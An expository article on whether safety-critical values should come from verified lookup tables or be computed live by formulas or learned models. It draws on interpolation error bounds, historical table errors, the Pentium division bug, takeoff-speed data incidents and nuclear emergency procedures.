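# When AI systems may compute safety-critical values live rather than read them from verified tables

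## Tables, formulas and learned models as sources of a safety-critical number

A safety-critical value is a number, setting or choice that can cause death or serious damage if it is wrong. Examples include the speed at which a pilot lifts an airliner's nose off the runway, the margin at which a nuclear reactor shuts down, and the rate at which a pump delivers insulin. People once read most such values from charts and tables that specialists had prepared in advance. Software now supplies many of them, and its designers have to decide where each number comes from.

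Software can read a safety-critical value from a lookup table, which stores outputs computed in advance for a list of inputs, or compute the value live from the current inputs. Live computation can use a fixed formula, which is an equation or conventional program written by people. It can also use a learned model, such as a neural network, which is a function whose parameters were set by training on data.

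The speed of sound in air is not itself a safety-critical number, but it can illustrate how a reviewer would check a table, a formula and a learned model. *Interpolation*, a set of MIT teaching notes (Patera and Yano, 2014), lists it at nine temperatures, from 230 to 310 kelvin in steps of ten. A reviewer can check all nine entries against an independent calculation in a morning. The notes also give a formula, √(γRT), where T is the temperature, γ is 1.4 (the ratio of specific heats for air) and R is the gas constant for air. The reviewer can't check the formula's output at every possible temperature, but can read every line of the method, ask where the 1.4 comes from and confirm that the code matches the equation. If the number came from a neural network trained on measured speeds, reading its parameters would tell the reviewer very little. The reviewer would have to test its outputs at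 particular temperatures or, with heavier mathematics, work out what outputs are possible over a whole range of them.

A reviewer has to show that a system does what its specification says, which engineers call verification, and that the specification is right for the real task, which they call validation. A program that reproduces a set of takeoff equations exactly passes verification, but it is still dangerous if the equations assume a dry runway and the real one is wet. Both verification and validation need a defined operational domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is approved.

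A wrong number can come about in four places:

- The inputs can be wrong. Airline crews have typed in the wrong takeoff weight, and a flawless table and a flawless formula then both give a correct answer for some other aircraft.
- The method can be wrong, because the equation, the assumptions or the training data misrepresent the real situation.
- The execution can be wrong: a slip in arithmetic, a programming fault, a misprint, a damaged memory cell.
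- The use of the output can be wrong. Someone reads the neighbouring column, or gives the right dose to the wrong patient.

Computing a table in advance mainly helps catch arithmetic errors, because people can check the calculations before anyone uses the table. It doesn't prevent someone from mistyping a weight, and it helps reveal flaws in the method only if someone uses the extra time to question it.

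### Between the entries of a table

A table holds answers only at its grid points, the combinations of inputs for which it has an entry. For any other inputs, the software must use a nearby entry or estimate the value, either by interpolating between entries or by extrapolating beyond them. At 283 kelvin, for example, the closest lower entry in the sound table (280 kelvin) gives 335.4 metres per second. A straight line between the 280 and 290 kelvin entries gives 337.2, and the formula gives 337.21.

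Straight-line interpolation has a worst case that anyone can calculate. Let f be the true function, x₀ and x₁ two neighbouring grid points, h the distance between them, and P the straight line through the two entries. The lecture notes *Error in Linear Interpolation* give the error at a point x as

f(x) − P(x) = ½ (x − x₀)(x − x₁) f″(c)

where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends, and c is some unknown point in the interval. The product (x − x₀)(x − x₁) reaches its greatest size, h²/4, halfway between the grid points. So

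|error| ≤ (h²/8) × max |f″|

and halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter, as *Piecewise polynomial interpolation*, another set of course notes, points out.

An aircraft's wing produces lift in proportion to the square of its speed, so the speed needed to carry a weight W grows with the square root of W. Suppose that speed, v, is 150 knots at 250 tonnes and the table has an entry every 10 tonnes. The second derivative is −v/(4W²), or −150/(4 × 250²) = −0.0006 knots per tonne squared, so the bound on the interpolation error is (10²/8) × 0.0006 = 0.0075 knots. At 255 tonnes the exact speed is 151.4926 knots and the interpolated speed is 151.4853, a difference of 0.0073, which is within the bound. No pilot could fly to that precision. Taking the closest lower entry without interpolating would give a much larger error, which Patera and Yano bound by the table spacing times the largest slope,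 here about 3 knots.

Linear interpolation on a square-root curve always gives a speed that is slightly too low, because the curve flattens as it rises and a straight line between two of its points lies underneath it. That is unsafe if the value is a minimum safe speed. Rounding up to the next whole knot fixes this, but rounding to the nearest knot does not, and it can add an error of half a knot, almost seventy times the interpolation error. Rounding can also add more error than interpolation in school logarithm tables. In *Error in Linear Interpolation*, interpolating at a step of 0.01 gives an error of at most 0.0000054, while entries printed to four decimals can be off by 0.00005.

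The bound assumes a smooth curve, but many safety-critical values have corners, such as a dose that rises with body weight until it reaches a fixed maximum. A designer has to put a grid point at the corner or work out the error there separately. Extrapolation is riskier still. Extending the line through the 250- and 260-tonne entries to 300 tonnes gives 164.85 knots, against a true value of 164.32. The error is about half a knot, more than seventy times the error at 255 tonnes, and the estimate is now too high instead of too low. This is a favourable case, because the same square-root law continues past the last entry. In a real aircraft, some other limit might apply there.

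### How tables grow

Most safety-critical values depend on more than one input. A takeoff speed can depend on weight, air pressure, temperature, wind, runway slope, runway condition and flap setting. A table with ten values for each of these seven inputs needs ten million entries. Halving the spacing between values cuts the interpolation error to a quarter, but it requires nineteen values per input and about 890 million entries.

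A large table is often harder to check than to store. Ten million four-byte numbers fit into 40 megabytes, but a person who spent ten seconds on each entry, eight hours a day, would need about nine and a half years to check them. In practice a second program has to do the checking, and the reviewer trusts that program much as the reviewer of a formula trusts the code that runs it. The great advantage of a table is that someone can inspect every entry, but this advantage weakens as the number of inputs grows, and a page of equations starts to seem easier to review.

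Better interpolation lets a table have fewer entries. For the logarithm table, *Error in Linear Interpolation* finds that a curve through three neighbouring entries allows a step of 0.04 with about the same error as a straight line at 0.01, so a quarter of the entries would be enough. More elaborate curves are not reliably better. The notes give the example of 1/(1 + x²) between −5 and 5, where a single polynomial through more and more evenly spaced points never converges to the true function. Designers who cannot shrink the table enough compute the value live, with a fixed formula if they have a good one. The table for aircraft collision avoidance has many millions of entries and no short equation behind it, so a learned model became a candidate to replace it.

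### Errors in printed tables

The case for tables depends on whether people use the extra time to check them and whether checking works. The evidence from about three centuries of printed mathematical tables is mixed.

Dionysius Lardner reviewed the accuracy of numerical tables in 1834, in an article about Charles Babbage's calculating machine (listed on Project Gutenberg as Babbage, *The calculating engine*). He picked forty tables at random from a private collection and counted more than 3,700 errors in their published lists of corrections. Some of the worst tables were ones that ships relied on. One reader found over a thousand errors in the first edition of the tables that Britain's Board of Longitude published for finding a ship's position. Another of the Board's publications came with seven pages of corrections, which also contained errors.

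Mistakes in tables could also go unnoticed for a long time. In 1917, a member of staff at the Royal Observatory marked some wrong figures in its copy of Charles Hutton's 1781 multiplication tables, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Nobody seems to have noticed them in the previous 136 years.

The usual check was to compare one table with another, on the theory that two people calculating independently were unlikely to make the same mistake. But many tables were not independent. According to Lardner's article, six errors in a logarithm table of 1628 by the Dutch publisher Adriaan Vlacq also appeared in thirteen sets of tables printed in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese edition that gave no source. One of the six arose in printing, after the value had been calculated correctly. The inking balls had pulled out a loose 4 and a loose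 8, and the printers put them back in each other's places.

Separate calculation was a better check, but it also failed at times. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the large French table project of the 1790s, sometimes received the same wrong number from three or more people. Two people computed the position of the star χ Cephei for an Astronomical Society catalogue and got identical wrong answers. Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but he got the same wrong answer and found the mistake only on his second attempt. People who follow the same procedure tend to make mistakes at the same step, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

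Babbage's 1827 logarithm table is probably the fairest test of how accurate printed tables could be, because he cared about accuracy more than almost anyone. *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) recounts that he corrected an existing French table rather than recalculating it, and had the proofs read nine times against other tables. The printer went bankrupt partway through, and the officer in charge of the late proofs was working from a tent on an Irish mountain. A twentieth-century check of the logarithms of numbers above 100,000 found two serious errors and 450 more in the last digit. The people who did the check still called it one of the most accurate tables ever printed, which suggests that most other tables had more errors.

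Babbage hoped that printing plates with fixed type would let tables, "by the gradual extirpation of error, at last become perfect". That is a reasonable hope for logarithms, which never change, but tables of the moon's position depended on theory and observations that astronomers were still refining. The British Nautical Almanac used one set from 1766 to 1776, then replaced it with a better one, and further improved sets followed in 1780, 1806 and 1812. A navigator with a perfect printing of the 1766 tables could still have been slightly wrong about where the moon was, because proofreading verifies that a table is printed correctly but does not validate its values against the moon's actual position.

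### The Pentium division fault

The best-known table error of the computer age was in a processor, where no typesetting or proofreading was involved. Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers using a fast version of long division in base four, in which each digit of the answer is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. At each step, the chip read the next digit from a lookup table of 2,048 cells, using seven bits of the running remainder and four bits of the divisor to pick the cell. Five of the cells contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

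The method tolerates small misjudgements, because in some ranges two neighbouring digits are both acceptable and later digits make up the difference. Later digits cannot correct a 0 in place of a 2. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that they can make up for a remainder of at most 8/3 times the divisor, and the false 0 pushes the remainder to nearly ten times the divisor. The quotient 14,909,255 / 11,009,918 should come to 1.35416585, and a faulty Pentium's answer was off by 0.0000465. For two numbers between 1 and 2, the error never exceeds about 0.00005.

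Five of the 2,048 cells in the Pentium's division table were wrong, but only about one random division in nine billion triggered the fault. Edelman proves that the chip could reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only when six particular bits of the divisor were all ones. Intel's testers found the problem in May 1994 and judged it trivial. That October, Nicely, a mathematics professor working on prime numbers, found that three Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441 while his older computers got it right. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

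Intel attributed the error to a faulty script that dropped five entries while loading the finished table into the chip's circuitry. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope, worked out the table's contents from the pattern of transistors, and found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless. All sixteen fit a single mathematical mistake. To allow for a rounding effect in the chip's adder, the engineers had to move some of the table's boundary lines down by 1/8, but they also moved one that should have stayed put. Shirriff's explanation is more convincing, because a copying error would be unlikely to drop exactly the entries that a misplaced line would cut off. Edelman, writing long before this analysis, did not claim to know the cause but also thought it was probably more than simple carelessness.

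The two explanations call for different checks. If a script lost the entries, comparing the chip with the engineers' master table would have caught the error. If the engineers drew the line in the wrong place, the master table was also wrong, and the chip would have matched it. Catching that error requires testing each cell against the inequalities that the division must satisfy. A computer can easily do this for 2,048 cells, and Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University published a method for it in 1995, after the fault was public. Ordinary testing was unlikely to help because people who believe that nothing can reach a cell will not write a test for it, a point Edelman quotes from the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt.

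According to Shirriff, Intel corrected the five cells and also put a 2 in every unused cell along that side of the table, so the exact position of the boundary no longer mattered. He reports that the new circuit needed about a third fewer terms than the old one.

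## Takeoff speeds: from printed charts to tablet software

An airliner's crew needs three speeds before every takeoff. V1 is the decision speed. If an engine fails before V1, the pilots can still stop on the runway, but after V1 they have to continue the takeoff. VR is the rotation speed, at which the pilot raises the nose. V2 is the speed at which the aircraft can climb safely with one engine failed. The crew also needs settings for thrust, flaps and tail trim.

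Takeoff speeds depend mainly on the aircraft's weight and flap setting. Whether the aircraft can take off at that weight, and how much thrust it needs, depends on the runway's length, slope and surface, the wind, the temperature, the air pressure and any obstacles beyond the far end. Airlines often use less than full thrust to reduce engine wear, choosing the setting to suit the planned weight. If the crew underestimates the weight, the pilot raises the nose too early and the engines produce too little thrust.

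### From flight tests to the approved manual

Manufacturers cannot flight-test every combination of weight, wind, temperature and runway, so engineers calculate the rest from the equations of motion, using the lift, drag and thrust established for the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this a first principles calculation in advisory circular AC 25.1581-1, *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012). The results go into the flight manual, which the FAA approves for each type of aircraft.

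Most of the numbers in a printed takeoff chart were calculated in advance from a fixed formula rather than measured directly. A crew that uses software instead of a chart still relies on a calculation, but the software does it minutes before takeoff rather than years before.

Pilots once did much of the remaining work by hand. They added up the weights of passengers, bags and fuel and looked up the speeds in tables and graphs. Then they wrote the speeds on a card and slid plastic markers around the rim of the airspeed indicator. Some airlines still worked this way when *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations* (Berman, Dismukes and Jobe, 2012) described the process for NASA.

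Reading a chart adds errors of its own. *Best practices for approval of Performance and MB applications on EFBs* (Tump, van Es and colleagues, 2015), a study by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), shows a graph from which the permitted weight can be read only to within about 100 kilograms. Two crews using the same graph can easily get different answers. Tables are usually more accurate than graphs, and software that solves the equations of motion gives the most accurate and consistent results. If accuracy were the only concern, there would be little reason to keep the printed chart.

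Appendix 1 of the FAA's circular covers computerized flight manuals. It defines a calculation as "any combination of table-lookup or arithmetic operations", so a manufacturer can use either method. The FAA asks the manufacturer to show that:

- the results match a first principles calculation or err on the safe side
- the program never labels a result as approved if it extrapolates beyond limits that the manufacturer and the FAA have agreed
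- users can understand how the inputs affect the results at least as well as they could from a paper manual, and can calculate many points and plot them
- wrong speeds or thrust settings are improbable, and there is a way to detect damaged programs or data, such as a checksum.

The plotting requirement is useful because a reviewer who plots the curve will see any sudden jump between two neighbouring weights. Such a jump can go unnoticed when the program gives one answer at a time.

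The circular isn't binding, and manufacturers can propose other ways to comply with the regulations. It doesn't cover software that pilots use in the cockpit, although a crew can carry a printout from the computerized manual. The FAA's draft replacement, *Airplane Flight Manual* (AC 25.1581-1A), has no issue date. It would cancel the 2012 version and move the guidance on computerized manuals to a new appendix. Its stated purpose is to clarify what information pilots need for safe operation, which has little to do with how software calculates a speed.

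### Software on the tablet

Pilots now usually calculate takeoff speeds on an electronic flight bag, a tablet or laptop that carries the airline's manuals and performance software. Tump and colleagues describe three ways to build the software. The most common is to combine the manufacturer's own calculation program with a database for the particular aircraft. Another is to interpolate between tables calculated in advance. If neither is available, a developer has to digitize the paper charts and write a program to estimate the values between their lines.

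European guidance allows all three. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes a version of it as *AMC5 SPA.EFB.100(b)(3) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*. Under this version, performance software should use data already published in the flight manual or performance manual, and it may interpolate within those data but should not extrapolate beyond them. The airline should test that the software gives the same answers for the same inputs, and that those answers agree with the flight manual across the aircraft's full range of operating conditions. The tests should include ordinary cases, extreme cases and the points where the limiting factor changes. The software should also check its database for unintended changes before calculating, and it should record every calculation so that the airline can keep the records for at least three months.

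The guidance sets no numerical tolerance, which is a gap. An airline has to examine and explain any difference it judges significant. One national authority that NLR surveyed remarked that an acceptable error is not easy to define. The right tolerance depends partly on the source, because nobody can expect software to match a graph more closely than a person can read it.

Testing every combination isn't practical either. Tump and colleagues suggest values to test for each input: two weights, two thrust settings, six runway surfaces, three winds, three slopes and so on. For an aircraft with three takeoff flap settings, the full set comes to 10,368 combinations, some of which are not permitted in practice. The researchers themselves warn only that an airline will easily exceed 1,000. They recommend concentrating on hot days at high airports, standard conditions, winter conditions and anything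 unusual about the airline's own routes. A chart that bends sharply at some temperature needs test points on both sides of the bend, for the same reason that a table needs a grid point at a corner.

In December 2024, EASA issued a bulletin, *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application*, because some airlines were not testing their tablet software properly. Airlines had been asking the agency how to test accuracy, and its inspections of national authorities' work had found that the methods were not always adequate. The problem was more common where the manufacturer no longer supplied a paper manual, because the airline then had no charts to compare with the tablet. The bulletin recommends that airlines verify that they have completed all the required tests. Airlines usually run the same cases on the tablet and on the paper charts. Where there are no charts, the airline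 should use the manufacturer's certified software, and the bulletin names the program to use for Airbus, Boeing and Embraer aircraft. If the results differ, the airline should take precautions until it has eliminated the difference. The recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition.

Comparing a manufacturer's tablet software with its certified software can miss errors if both use the same calculation code. Agreement then shows that the airline has loaded the right aircraft, engines and data, but a fault in the shared code would produce the same wrong answer in both. Comparing logarithm tables in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had the same weakness when one table had been copied from another. Regulators have to catch such faults earlier, when the manufacturer seeks approval for the code.

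### Where the errors come from

Tump and colleagues conclude that data entry errors by pilots are the most common factor in incidents involving electronic flight bags. NLR reviewed published reports, sent questionnaires to 29 national aviation authorities, interviewed two of them and held a session in which specialists listed 41 hazards. Only eleven authorities replied, and three of those had never approved this kind of software. The conclusion comes mainly from the review, which lists nine accidents and incidents between 1999 and 2012. In seven, the crew used a wrong takeoff weight or figures calculated from one.

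Nine cases is a small sample, and the label "pilot entry" does not fit all of them. In one, an Airbus A330 took off in October 2008 with speeds that a dispatcher had calculated for 120.8 tonnes instead of 210.2. The captain and first officer each took the numbers from the dispatcher by telephone, and the numbers matched when they compared them. In another, a Boeing 737 ran off the end of a snowy runway at Chicago in 2005. The contributing factors included the airline's unclear guidance and a landing program that did not show pilots the assumptions behind its answer. Under the European guidance, those assumptions should now be at least as clear as on a printed table.

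Berman and colleagues studied the whole process, from loading the bags to setting the flaps. They searched NASA's confidential reporting system for US airline reports from January 2000 to October 2009 and found 1,116 that matched their keywords. A pilot on the team judged 246 of them relevant. The team drew a random sample of 100, which contained 112 errors. Ground staff made 69 of the errors and flight crews made 43. Only five involved entering data into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, and only one of those was a pure typing mistake.

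The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because NLR concentrated on incidents with cockpit software while Berman's team included errors that reached the cockpit on paper. Neither can show how often each kind of error happens. Pilots wrote 98 of the 100 reports in the NASA sample, and they can report only the errors they know about. The sample is better evidence of how errors get through. In 77 of the 112 cases, the pilots received wrong information from the ground, and in 64 of those nobody caught it in time.

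Automatic systems caught two of the 112 errors before they could do harm, and people caught another 18. For 13 of those 18, the report gave enough detail to show how. A required procedure revealed two, and pilots caught the other 11 because they noticed something odd and checked it on their own initiative. One pilot, who had flown the aircraft for years, received a V1 of −35 knots over the onboard data link. He knew the number was absurd, but he worried about what would have happened if it had been 122 instead of the normal 145.

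His example is one of the rare cases in which the inputs were right and the output was wrong. In another, a very cold laptop produced a false trim setting. The aircraft's nose pitched up during the takeoff run, and the crew had to stop at high speed. Such failures are a disadvantage of live computation, since cold does not alter the figures on a printed page. But they were few in the sample compared with errors in weights, passenger counts and arithmetic.

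### Emirates flight 407

Emirates flight 407 taxied out at Melbourne at about 10:30 pm on 20 March 2009, three hours after sunset and with no moon (Ballard, 2021, *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*). The aircraft, an Airbus A340-500 bound for Dubai, carried 257 passengers and 18 crew, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated the accident.

The takeoff weight was 362 tonnes, but a pilot entered 262 tonnes in the tablet software, which was 100 tonnes too low. Berman and colleagues describe the error this way in one passage, but in another they group it with cases in which pilots mistakenly entered the weight without fuel. The ATSB, as quoted in Australian Aviation, concluded only that someone had inadvertently entered an incorrect weight.

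The speed that an aircraft needs grows with the square root of its weight. The entered weight was 72 per cent of the true weight, and

√(262 / 362) = 0.851

so the rule gives speeds about 15 per cent too low. If the correct rotation speed were 160 knots, for example, the software would have given 136. The real difference can be smaller or larger, because the software may also choose a different flap setting for a lighter aircraft. At a speed that suits 262 tonnes, the wings produce only about 72 per cent of the lift that the real aircraft needs. The pilot has to raise the nose further to make up the difference, and the tail can hit the ground.

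Low thrust made things worse. The distance that an aircraft needs to reach a speed v with a steady acceleration a is v²/2a. The square of the required speed rises in proportion to weight, and for a given thrust the acceleration falls in proportion to weight. If drag and friction are left out, the distance therefore grows with the square of the weight:

(362 / 262)² = 1.91

With thrust chosen for 262 tonnes, the aircraft would need nearly twice the calculated distance to reach its correct rotation speed.

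The A340 accelerated very slowly. Just before the end of the runway, the pilot pulled the nose up hard and the tail struck the surface. The aircraft ran through the grass beyond the runway, hit an airport structure and slowly climbed away. The crew dumped fuel over Port Phillip Bay and came back to land, and nobody was hurt. Inspectors found that the runway had worn through the skin under the tail in places and that grass and soil had got into the airframe, according to the accident summary *A345, Melbourne Australia, 2009*.

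The airline had several checks that could have caught the error. Berman and colleagues quote the explanations in the ATSB's final report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun*.

The crew's first chance to catch the error was to compare results from their two tablets, but they made the calculation on only one.

The procedures also required the crew to compare takeoff weights three times: during the performance calculation check, during the takeoff data check and when confirming the loadsheet, which lists the aircraft's final weights. They completed only the loadsheet confirmation. The investigators thought the comparisons may have seemed redundant because they came close together and the crew already had the final weights. Distractions and interruptions may also have led the pilots to skip steps. The airline had written its procedures for information that arrives in a fixed order, but it often doesn't,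 and an interrupted crew can resume in the wrong place.

In one check, the pilots were supposed to compare the weight on the flight plan form, which they had copied from the tablet, with the weight in the flight management system, which was close to correct. One pilot read the wrong weight aloud from the form, then quickly "corrected" it to a figure nearer to what he expected. That figure nearly matched the one in the flight management system, so the check appeared to pass.

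The flight computer therefore held roughly the right weight while the tablet held one that was 100 tonnes too low. A simple automatic comparison would have found the difference, but the two devices were linked only by a person reading one number from a form and another from a screen.

### Would a printed table have caught it?

A printed table probably would not have prevented the error. An A340-500 can take off at 262 tonnes on a shorter flight, so the table would need an entry for that weight, and a pilot with the wrong weight in mind would find it. In one of the NASA reports, a crew made a very similar error with a printed speed card. They used the card for 270,000 pounds when their aircraft weighed 370,000, and the aircraft took off and climbed poorly.

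Tables also allow mistakes that software can prevent. *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists a wrong takeoff weight as the most frequent source of errors in takeoff parameters, but also mentions wrong charts and wrong software versions. A copy of the article adds wrong rows and columns. Berman and colleagues summarize an Australian review of twenty international accidents and incidents, in which the equipment most often involved was paper documents, including tables and graphs, and laptop computers.

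The best argument for the table is that pilots who add up the weights and look up the speeds every day learn what normal numbers look like. A French study from 2008, which Berman and colleagues also summarize, found that airline pilots had lost this working knowledge. One pilot in the NASA sample, whose computer-generated form had left out 100 passengers, admitted that he had stopped looking for mathematical errors when his airline introduced the form. This is a drawback of automation, though the French researchers did not think pilots' sense of normal values was a sufficient safeguard. Only 8 of the 30 pilots they surveyed said they used it to catch errors.

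A table also can't carry over data from the previous flight. In October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed on takeoff from Halifax in Canada, killing all seven people on board. It weighed about 353 tonnes at takeoff, but the laptop had apparently kept the 240 tonnes from its previous departure. Tump and colleagues list a 2012 incident at Chambéry in France in which a tablet came out of standby with the last flight's weight still in it. The European guidance now recommends that software delete old inputs and results after a long time in standby. With a table, the crew has to find a new row for every flight, and at Halifax that step might have prompted someone to look up the new weight.

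### Recent incidents and automatic checks

The usual defence, which the European guidance also recommends, is for each pilot to calculate the speeds separately and compare the results. This check failed on a LATAM Boeing 777 that struck its tail during takeoff from Milan on 9 July 2024. FlightGlobal reports that Italian investigators found a weight error of 100 tonnes. According to a summary on a forum of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a training captain made a mistake in mental arithmetic and announced a takeoff weight of 228.8 tonnes instead of 328.4. Both pilots entered the number they had heard, so their results matched. The crew tried to lift off at 149 knots, about 30 knots too slow. The square-root rule gives almost the same shortfall, since 149 knots at 228.8 tonnes corresponds to 178.5 knots at 328.4 tonnes.

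A separate calculation also won't catch an error in the official weight, because both pilots start from the same figure. On 1 December 2024, a Qantas Boeing 737 left Canberra with 51 more passengers than its loadsheet showed. The ATSB's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025) explains that an error in the airline's departure system had listed those passengers as not on board. The loadsheet weight was 4,291 kilograms too low, which made the takeoff speeds 3 to 4 knots too low.

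Takeoff settings can also be wrong because of the runway data, even when the weight is correct. On 22 April 2025, the crew of a Boeing 737 at London Luton accepted a takeoff from partway along the runway. This reduced the available distance from 2,116 metres to 1,771 and raised the required thrust setting from 81.4 to 85.2 per cent, according to UKFSC's *Boeing 737-8 G-CRUX* (2026). The crew had not correctly updated the flight management system, and the engines ran at 82.1 per cent. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2026), found that fewer than 162 metres of paved runway remained when the nose came up. The aircraft was 13 feet above the ground at the runway threshold.

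Two defences, applied properly, would have had different results in these cases:

| Takeoff | Error | Each pilot calculates from the loadsheet | Aircraft weighs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2009 | 262 tonnes entered for 362 | Catches it | Catches it |
| Milan, 2024 | Both pilots entered a wrong spoken weight | Catches it | Catches it |
| Canberra, 2024 | 51 passengers missing from the loadsheet | Misses it | Catches it if accurate to about 4 tonnes |
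| Luton, 2025 | Thrust too low for the shortened runway | Catches it only if they redo it for the new starting point and update the flight computer | Misses it |

The simplest automatic check tests whether a number is plausible. It would reject a V1 of −35 knots or a flight with no passengers, but it would accept 262 tonnes for an A340. A comparison with the planned weight is more sensitive, but one airline in the NASA study had a laptop check that raised an alert only when the weight without fuel was more than 1,000 pounds above the dispatcher's estimate. That check was meant to ensure that there was enough fuel. It would not catch a missing load, which makes the recorded weight too low and can make the takeoff speeds dangerously low.

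Sensors in the landing gear can estimate an aircraft's weight independently of the loadsheet, the tablet and anything the pilots say to each other. Berman and colleagues judged that a good weighing system, properly used, could have caught eight of the sixteen errors with major consequences in their sample. Engineers have worked on such systems since the 1940s but have struggled to make them accurate enough to replace the loadsheet. A cross-check can be much less precise. The A330 that took off in 2008 with speeds for 120.8 tonnes had equipment that correctly sensed its weight. The equipment sent the figure to the flight recorder, where investigators later found it, but not to the pilots' displays.

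People still have to believe the warning. In another of the NASA reports, an aircraft's sensors gave a different centre of gravity from the loadsheet. The flight manual's procedure was to call maintenance, who tended to assume the sensors were faulty. The crew suspected the sensors might be right and taxied back to the gate, but the station manager refused to open the cargo holds because she had a signed form from the loaders. The Milan crew also had a warning of sorts, since the aircraft displayed "V-speeds unavailable" before takeoff.

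Most modern aircraft still have limited automatic protection against wrong takeoff data, according to the CAA's *Safety Notice SN-2026/007* (2026). The flight systems may accept a wrong weight, temperature or runway length and use it as if it were correct. The main defences are therefore procedures and people, although manufacturers are developing automatic alerts. EASA's *NPA 2025-01* (2025) proposed changes to the agency's rules for large aeroplanes to address both wrong takeoff data and takeoffs from the wrong position. Luton shows why the proposal needs to cover position too. The crew had already calculated the right thrust for a runway that was 345 metres longer, and the aircraft's weight was not the problem.

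## Nuclear emergency procedures and the limits on operator calculation

A nuclear plant's emergency operating procedures are the written steps that its control room crew follows after an unexpected reactor shutdown or when a safety system starts. Many of the steps depend on a number, such as the pressure at which the crew should start or stop a pump. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the crew can't put off the emergency to recalculate a number the way an airline crew can delay a takeoff to recalculate a speed.

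In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid at around 300 °C. If the pressure falls too far or the temperature rises too high, the water boils, and steam cools the fuel much less effectively. Operators therefore watch the subcooling margin, which is the water's boiling temperature at the current pressure minus its actual temperature.

### The rewriting after Three Mile Island

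On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found the relevant procedures "at least very confusing" and said operators could read them in a way that led to their mistakes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had noticed the same mistake in an earlier, very similar accident, but operators never received clear new instructions.

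The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave plants until January 1980 to set a schedule for installing a meter that shows the margin to boiling. The plants also had to write procedures for detecting poor core cooling with their existing instruments.

Many of the old emergency procedures covered a single type of accident, so the crew had to diagnose the accident before it could choose the right procedure. The new procedures had to let operators keep the reactor safe without a diagnosis, by responding to readings such as pressure, temperature and water level. In its guidance, the NRC also asked for procedures covering less severe but more likely emergencies, which plants had neglected.

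In August 1982, the NRC published NUREG-0899, *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures*. That December, a letter from Eisenhut, the NRC's director of licensing, set out requirements for plants, including upgraded procedures and displays of the most important safety readings. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, each plant also had to submit a package explaining how it would write its procedures.

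### What the guidance says about arithmetic

Section 5.6.9 of NUREG-0899 advises procedure writers to minimize formulas and calculations, because they take time and invite error. Related advice is that units should match the instruments, so that nobody has to convert them, and that tolerances should show how far a value can vary. An operator told to hold a tank between 45 and 55 per cent, rather than at 50, doesn't have to decide whether 48 is good enough. Figures and tables should help the crew make decisions.

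This advice is about arithmetic by people under stress, so it doesn't by itself forbid a machine from calculating the same number. Some reactors shut down automatically when a computed margin is too small. The advice doesn't ban arithmetic by people either. The NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* (1985), a guide for the staff who assessed the plants' packages, lists formulas and calculations as optional. A plant that uses them should explain in its guide for procedure writers how to present them.

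In practice, engineers do most of the calculation months or years in advance, when people have time to check it, instead of leaving it to operators in the control room.

### Finding the margin to boiling by hand

Suppose the pressure is 10 megapascals (MPa), about a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and the water is at 290 °C. The operator finds 10 MPa in a steam table, which lists the boiling temperature of water at different pressures, and reads 311.0 °C. The operator then subtracts 290 and gets a margin of 21 degrees.

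If the pressure is 9.5 MPa and the table lists only whole megapascals, the operator has to interpolate between 303.3 °C and 311.0 °C. Linear interpolation gives about 307.2 °C, less than a tenth of a degree below the true value. This error is safe because it makes the margin look smaller than it is, whereas a slightly low value was unsafe for takeoff speeds.

The calculation is harder with real instruments. A 2019 exam question for reactor operators, reproduced in nostem's *Q69 — SG Tube Leak Subcooling Calculation*, describes a leak in a steam generator tube. The crew has to lower the reactor's pressure to slow the leak while keeping a subcooling margin of 20 to 40 °F. The margin display has failed. The pressure gauge reads 1,200 pounds per square inch, the average water temperature is 530 °F, and the hottest thermocouple at the top of the core reads 540 °F.

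The gauge measures pressure above atmospheric pressure, but steam tables normally use absolute pressure, so the operator must first add 14.7 pounds per square inch. At the resulting 1,214.7 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 569 °F. Boiling starts where the water is hottest, here 540 °F, so the margin is 569 − 540 = 29 °F. Forgetting to add 14.7 gives 27 °F, which does little harm. Using the average temperature gives 39 °F, and a crew relying on that figure might think it could safely give up another 19 °F of margin when it could give up only 9 °F.

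### Allowing for wrong readings

The margin can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the pressure and temperature readings come from imperfect instruments. Public Service Electric & Gas, which ran the Salem plant in New Jersey, calculated the errors in both sets of instrument channels for the NRC, and from those the error in the margin.

The same error in a pressure reading matters much more at low pressure. If the gauge reads 10 MPa when the true pressure is 9.7, the operator overestimates the boiling temperature by 2.2 degrees. If it reads 1 MPa when the true pressure is 0.7, the overestimate is 15 degrees. A procedure that allows a fixed five degrees for instrument error would be adequate in the first case but dangerous in the second, and operators can expect pressure to fall when a reactor is losing water.

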